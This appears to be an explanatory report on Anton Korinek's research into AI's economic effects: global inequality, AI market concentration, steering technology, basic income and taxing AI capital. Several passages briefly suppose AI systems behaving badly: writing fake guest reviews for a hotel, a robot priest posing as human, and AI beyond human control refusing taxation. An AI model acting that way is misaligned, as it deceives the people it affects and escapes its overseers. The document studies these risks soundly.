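These estimates all cover the United States, where many of the companies that stand to profit are based. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021), in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, consider poorer countries more vulnerable. Many of these countries have developed by exporting goods and services that their lower wages let them produce more cheaply than rich countries could. If machines do that work for less, this advantage may vanish, and the profits will go to the few countries that lead in technology. The three economists fear that this could reverse part of the past half century's progress against poverty.

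Compensation is also harder to arrange across borders. The American government could tax AI companies to support American accountants, but the government of Bangladesh cannot tax those companies to support garment workers. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz recommend that developing countries use taxes and public spending to share gains at home and encourage technologies that employ people. They also call for international rules on tax, competition and intellectual property that would leave poorer countries a larger share of the gains. These rules matter most to countries with few winners of their own to tax, and they require the consent of the countries that are ahead.

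### Will a few companies keep the gains?

The 2026 scenarios assume competitive markets, so they cannot show what happens if AI companies charge monopoly prices. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) points out that forecasts of large productivity gains assume broad access to affordable AI, which depends largely on competition. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra examine whether that competition will last.

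Training a leading model costs a great deal, but running it for one more customer costs little, so a company with more customers has a lower cost per customer. It can also use the same model for many tasks, such as writing code, planning holidays and editing documents. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and spending on such computing had been roughly tripling every year. Unless revenues grow as fast, the market will support fewer and fewer companies. Newcomers also need engineers and data, which are scarce but which established technology companies have in plenty.

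Digital platforms competed fiercely and lost large sums for years before a few winners began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra see a similar risk for AI. One pressure toward monopoly is weaker, because a person gains little from other people using the same chatbot, whereas a social network is useless without other users. But in AI, a company with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, and its lead may grow until nobody can catch up.

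In 2024, the market for AI models was still competitive. OpenAI's top model beat the fourth-ranked one in only about 58 percent of direct comparisons by users. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and Meta was giving its models away. An earlier draft of the study, from September 2023, had described OpenAI as far ahead, and Economic Policy's summary, *AI monopolies*, warned of extreme concentration. By November 2024, 16 companies had overtaken the original GPT-4. The chip market was far more concentrated, with Nvidia holding an estimated 98 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors.

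Korinek and Vipra match their remedies to these forces:

- **Data:** create public datasets and, in some cases, require companies to share data.
- **Switching:** set common technical standards so that business customers can change supplier easily.
- **Self-reinforcing leads:** require companies to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools.
- **Mergers and exclusive deals:** give regulators stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions in advance, and scrutinize partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers.
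- **Equal treatment:** require dominant providers to serve similar customers on similar terms, as electricity companies must.

Sharing research and releasing powerful models can also help people who want to misuse them, and Korinek and Vipra add safety caveats to both ideas.

Competition at the top of the AI market is still strong in late 2026. Epoch AI (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model was roughly level with Anthropic's. The Rundown AI (2026) reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Amazon has released a downloadable model that did worse than a leading Anthropic model on a coding test but cost a tenth as much.

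The cost of competing in AI has risen, as Korinek and Vipra expected. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reported that Anthropic had made an operating loss and committed to about $895 billion in future spending. Firms in the platform markets also competed at a loss before one or a few of them came to dominate.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, notes that concentration can rise simply because efficient companies win customers. Market shares alone therefore will not settle the question, and access to the best models may reveal more. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because the model was so good at hacking. The safety reason was serious, but those organizations still got a powerful tool before their competitors. Korinek and Vipra had warned that such unequal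 early access could harm competition.

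## What does he propose that companies and governments do?

While human labor is still valuable, Korinek wants companies and governments to favor inventions that raise wages. If labor loses most of its value, people will need income that does not come from work, and governments will need something other than wages to tax. His proposals for these two situations sometimes conflict, most clearly over whether to tax robots.

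### Choosing inventions that raise wages

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue that when redistribution is costly, a government that cares about poorer workers should value an invention partly by its effect on their wages, because the choice of technology also affects who ends up poor. If the government could move money between people at no cost, it should let firms choose whatever produces the most and then share out the proceeds.

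Suppose a delivery company can introduce either a navigation assistant for its drivers or self-driving vans, and each would add $10 million to its profits. The assistant makes drivers more valuable, so employers across the city have to pay them $5 million more in total. The vans make drivers less valuable, so employers pay them $5 million less. The company has no reason to prefer either. But if an extra dollar is worth twice as much to a driver as to a business owner, the benefits to society, measured in owners' dollars, are very different:

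- **Assistant:** 10 + (2 × 5) − 5 = $15 million
- **Self-driving vans:** 10 − (2 × 5) + 5 = $5 million

A $5 million subsidy for the assistant and a $5 million tax on the vans would lead the company to choose as the planner would. For a single kind of labor, the general formula for the tax is

τ = −(∂w/∂A) × Cov(u′, ℓ)

Here ∂w/∂A is the technology's effect on the wage, ℓ is how much of this labor a person supplies, and u′ is what an extra dollar is worth to that person. The covariance is positive if the people who depend on the wage also need money most. In that case, a technology that raises their wage gets a subsidy (a negative tax).

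Firms already steer technology, sometimes away from higher output. In one of the models, a firm gives up some productivity to keep jobs unspecialized, because workers who are easy to replace cannot bargain for higher pay. A planner who cared about workers would choose the more specialized, more productive method.

Korinek and Stiglitz think several groups could steer technological progress. Inventors could consider how their work affects wages, as many already consider bias. Works councils could press for tools that support staff, and governments could judge research proposals partly by their likely effect on jobs. Governments could also cut taxes on labor. They tax it more heavily than anything else used in production, which gives firms a reason to replace workers.

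### Wrong guesses and lost output

Planners may not know which inventions help workers. Ride-hailing apps let drivers spend less time looking for passengers, but Korinek and Stiglitz think drivers' pay probably fell, because demand for rides did not grow enough to absorb all the extra driving. In their model, if capital and labor are poor substitutes, as most economists assume, the way to raise wages is to make machines, rather than workers, more productive. This is hard to reconcile with their enthusiasm for intelligent assistants, which they classify as making workers more productive. They admit that the more fundamental an invention is, the harder its effects are to predict, and suggest that governments could commit to acting once the effects are clear.

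Anthropic is also unsure whether it can steer AI toward augmenting workers. Its chief economist, Peter McCrory, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that his team was exploring the question. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). When the economist Jason Furman asked how he would classify a model that replaced Furman's research assistant, McCrory answered that it would augment Furman and displace the assistant. A company that wants to favor augmentation would therefore have to decide whose work to augment.

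Steering also reduces output, though the first losses can be small. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model of automation, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks left to them. Suppose output is highest when machines do 40 percent of tasks. Limiting machines to 30 percent lowers output by only about 2 percent and raises workers' income by 14 percent. Going down to 10 percent lowers output by another 18 percent and raises workers' income by only 5 percent more.

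Korinek and Suh simulate a much longer restraint, in which a government limits automation so that wages grow as fast as possible. They use the scenario in which machines can do every human task after 20 years. The limit has no effect until year 14, after which wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it forgoes almost 100 percent of what it could have produced. By then, even a very wasteful system of redistribution could leave workers better off than the limit does. The government would also have to enforce the limit on firms with more and more to gain from breaking it.

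Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in the latest version of *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering becomes more valuable as technology begins to devalue labor. Beyond a threshold its benefits decline, because once labor contributes little to production, no choice of technology can raise wages much. Governments should then rely more on redistribution.

Steering should therefore happen before that threshold, and owners and consumers bear the resulting loss of output. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek presents steering as a way to gain time to build new institutions.

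### When an AI serves only its operator

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where an AI does what its operator wants, from social alignment, where it also respects the people it affects. A self-driving van that does exactly what its owner wants can still hurt other drivers, who had no say.

A hotel might ask an AI system to write hundreds of glowing reviews by invented guests. A system that does this well is directly aligned, but it misleads travelers and takes business from honest hotels. Better engineering can make a system follow its operator's wishes more reliably, but it cannot settle the conflict between the hotel and everyone else.

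Korinek and Balwit want society to enforce existing norms on AI developers and operators, for example by punishing a hotel for fake reviews. They also want new norms that apply directly to AI systems, such as a rule that a system must never pose as a customer. These norms would disadvantage operators whenever their interests clashed with other people's. A developer who builds in such a rule may lose customers to one who does not, so voluntary norms may not last.

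### Income without a job

Korinek argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that if AI disrupts labor markets, societies will need ways of distributing income that do not depend on work, such as a universal basic income. Most social insurance is tied to work. Pensions depend on years of employment, unemployment benefits go to people who have lost a job, and in many countries health benefits come through an employer.

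Korinek suggests starting with a small "Seed Universal Income." As the Institute for New Economic Thinking's article describes it, the payment would grow automatically with non-labor income, so nobody would have to predict when wages will fall. It would stay small if AI fell short of expectations, but if machines took over most work, it would grow as wages stopped supporting people. The money would come from the gains that now go to owners of capital.

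But a small seed payment would not replace lost wages. In the extreme scenario for 2030, non-labor income rises from 40 to about 73 units for every 100 units the economy would produce without AI. A payment set at 5 percent of that income would rise from 2 units to less than 4, shared among the whole population, while cognitive workers alone would lose nearly 12. Governments would also have to raise the percentage, which owners of capital would have good reason to resist.

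Work also provides structure, identity, status and social connections. Korinek and Megan Juelfs consider in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* whether governments should therefore make payments depend on having a job. They find two good reasons to do so, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*:

- **People may undervalue work.** They may not realize how much structure a job gives their day until they lose it.
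- **Work may benefit others.** Widespread employment might strengthen social ties or political stability.

Otherwise, people are best off if they receive the same payment whether or not they choose to work. Korinek thinks it becomes optimal to phase out work gradually as machines produce more and labor loses value. The same logic would justify discouraging a job if it harmed others or if people overestimated how much it benefited them.

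In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), the Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl doubts that a large basic income would help societies cope with mass displacement. He would rather subsidize work, including meaningful tasks that the market does not pay for and new jobs in fields such as space development. Much of this disagreement is about the factual question of whether people without jobs find structure and company elsewhere. If they do, the case for free choice holds. If most do not, Korinek and Juelfs's own exceptions support Weinzierl. He concedes that nobody may know the full effects of a large, lasting basic income until a country tries one.

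### Jobs that people may keep for themselves

Some jobs may survive because society wants people to do them. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Korinek and Suh show that enough such jobs could keep labor scarce and wages growing even after machines can do everything.

Korinek and Juelfs see two threats to these jobs. If AI judges proved much fairer and more consistent than human judges, it might become hard to justify letting humans decide cases. And if robots became indistinguishable from people, customers could no longer be sure whom they were dealing with; a robot priest, for example, might perform slightly imperfectly to pass as human.

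Korinek lists other work that people may want humans to do, including therapy, childcare, sports and ballet. He adds judging whether AI systems behave in line with human values, since relying on AI for this could let the systems drift away from those values. Customers who choose a human would give up a machine's better performance, and he expects demand for human service to shrink as the performance gap grows.

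### Eight problems for policymakers

Korinek's 2024 paper sets these questions within a wider agenda of eight challenges:

- **Income distribution:** most of the gains from AGI could go to owners of capital, and poorer countries have no world government to compensate them.
- **Education:** many skills will lose their market value. Schools should teach students to work with AI in the near term, and to be informed citizens in any case.
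- **Political stability:** people who lose both income and purpose may turn to authoritarian movements.
- **Macroeconomic policy:** unemployment may no longer be a useful guide to inflation, and governments will need new sources of revenue.
- **Competition:** regulators will have to prevent one or a few companies from dominating AI.
- **Intellectual property:** when AI can invent quickly, today's patents and copyrights may reward its owners far more than necessary.
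- **Environment:** very rapid growth could cause a huge rise in energy use and emissions, although AI may also speed up the development of clean energy.
- **Global governance:** a few companies and countries would pay to make AI safe while everyone benefited, so they may spend too little unless others share the cost.

For most of these, the paper describes the problem in more detail than the remedy. Korinek has since worked out much more specific proposals on tax.

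### What to tax when wages shrink

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. In their technical paper, Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labor can raise as a share of output:

R/Y = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labor's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut back on work when their after-tax pay falls. If ε is 0.5, labor taxes can raise at most 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent. Once labor's share falls below about 29 percent, no labor tax can raise the 25 percent of GDP that American governments now collect. Even in the extreme scenario for 2030, labor's share is 45 percent, well above that point. Output might also grow so much that labor taxes would raise more money than they do today, even as a smaller share of output.

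Korinek and Lockwood propose different measures for different stages of this change. The table gives the main difficulty with each.

| Proposal | What would trigger it | Who would pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public stakes in AI companies | Nothing, as governments can start now | Taxpayers, who fund the shares | The shares may lose value |
| Windfall clauses, by which companies promise to share exceptional gains | Exceptional profits | The companies' owners | The promises are voluntary |
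| Higher taxes on consumption | A falling labor share | Everyone who spends, including owners of capital | Poorer people spend more of their income |
| Taxes on rents, meaning returns beyond what an investment needs to be worthwhile | Worthwhile now, more so as labor's share falls | Owners of land, radio spectrum, unique datasets or monopolies | Rents are hard to tell from rewards for risk |
| A tax on AGI's capital | AI systems absorb much of what they produce | AI systems or their owners | Humans may not be able to enforce it |

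A constant tax of 25 percent on purchases is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on both wages and existing wealth, because people pay it when they spend either. Unlike a tax on the normal return to capital, it does not discourage saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or later. Raising all current US tax revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5 percent.

To address the worry about poorer people, Korinek and Lockwood say governments can make the consumption tax progressive, by taxing each person's income minus savings at rising rates, and use the revenue for payments to everyone. If evasion or other practical problems limit the consumption tax, some tax on ordinary returns to capital also becomes worthwhile.

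The same reasoning determines which AI taxes make sense while people are still the main consumers. A tax on the text that a consumer chatbot generates is a consumption tax, but taxing the chatbot's use in a factory, or taxing robots and data centers, would discourage investment. The argument rests on a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. This advice suits AI companies, and Korinek sat on Anthropic's economic advisory council when he published it, though Anthropic had no input.

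His work with Stiglitz gives a reason to tax robots anyway. A robot tax is a poor way to raise money, but it can encourage firms to develop tools that raise wages. Korinek and Lockwood accept this argument as long as redistribution is costly and labor still matters. Whether to tax robots in the near term therefore depends on how well a country can compensate displaced workers by other means.

### Harvesting the output of autonomous AI

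In the most distant stage, AI systems might put most of what they produce into more data centers and power plants. Little would reach people as wages or spending, so a government would have to tax AI's capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. Each year the government takes a fraction τ for people to consume, and the rest keeps growing:

Kₜ₊₁ = (1 − τ) × G × Kₜ

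K is the AI's capital and G is how much it grows in a year before tax. In the simplest version, the best rate is τ = 1 − β, where β is how much people today value consumption a year from now relative to consumption now. With β at 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. The tax applies to all the AI's resources after its own spending, including the capital itself, so it is much heavier than a 4 percent tax on profits. Capital that would grow by 20 percent a year untaxed would grow by about 15 percent with the tax.

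The best rate in the same example rises from 4 percent to 11 percent if people are less willing to give up consumption now for more later, an assumption Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic.

Weinzierl thinks taxing AI's capital would be fairly easy if humans stayed in charge. Most countries already tax profits and dividends, and he argues such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate. But if AI were beyond human control, he sees no reason it would let anyone tax it. Korinek and Lockwood's model does not resolve this objection, because it assumes the government can always collect taxes.

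### The Bank of England keynote

Korinek presented much of this agenda to central bankers in a keynote at the Bank of England in June 2026. He worked for Anthropic by then, but stated in his slides, *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), that the views were his own. He separated taxes that raise revenue from taxes that prevent harm or steer technology, and marked "robot taxation" with a question mark. He also asked whether work should be mandatory and worried about how a world with less work would distribute meaning and agency.

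For central banks, he described two forces acting on the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Heavy investment in AI pushes it up, while labor market disruption pushes it down because workers who fear for their jobs save more and spend less.

Korinek considers government taxes and spending the best response when lost jobs reduce demand in part of the economy. A central bank has a single interest rate for the whole economy, so cutting it to help businesses whose customers had lost their jobs would also make borrowing cheaper for companies building data centers. However, taxpayers would bear the cost of this response, and legislatures usually act more slowly than central banks. A payment that rises automatically, like the Seed Universal Income, would avoid some of that delay if lawmakers set it up before the job losses began.
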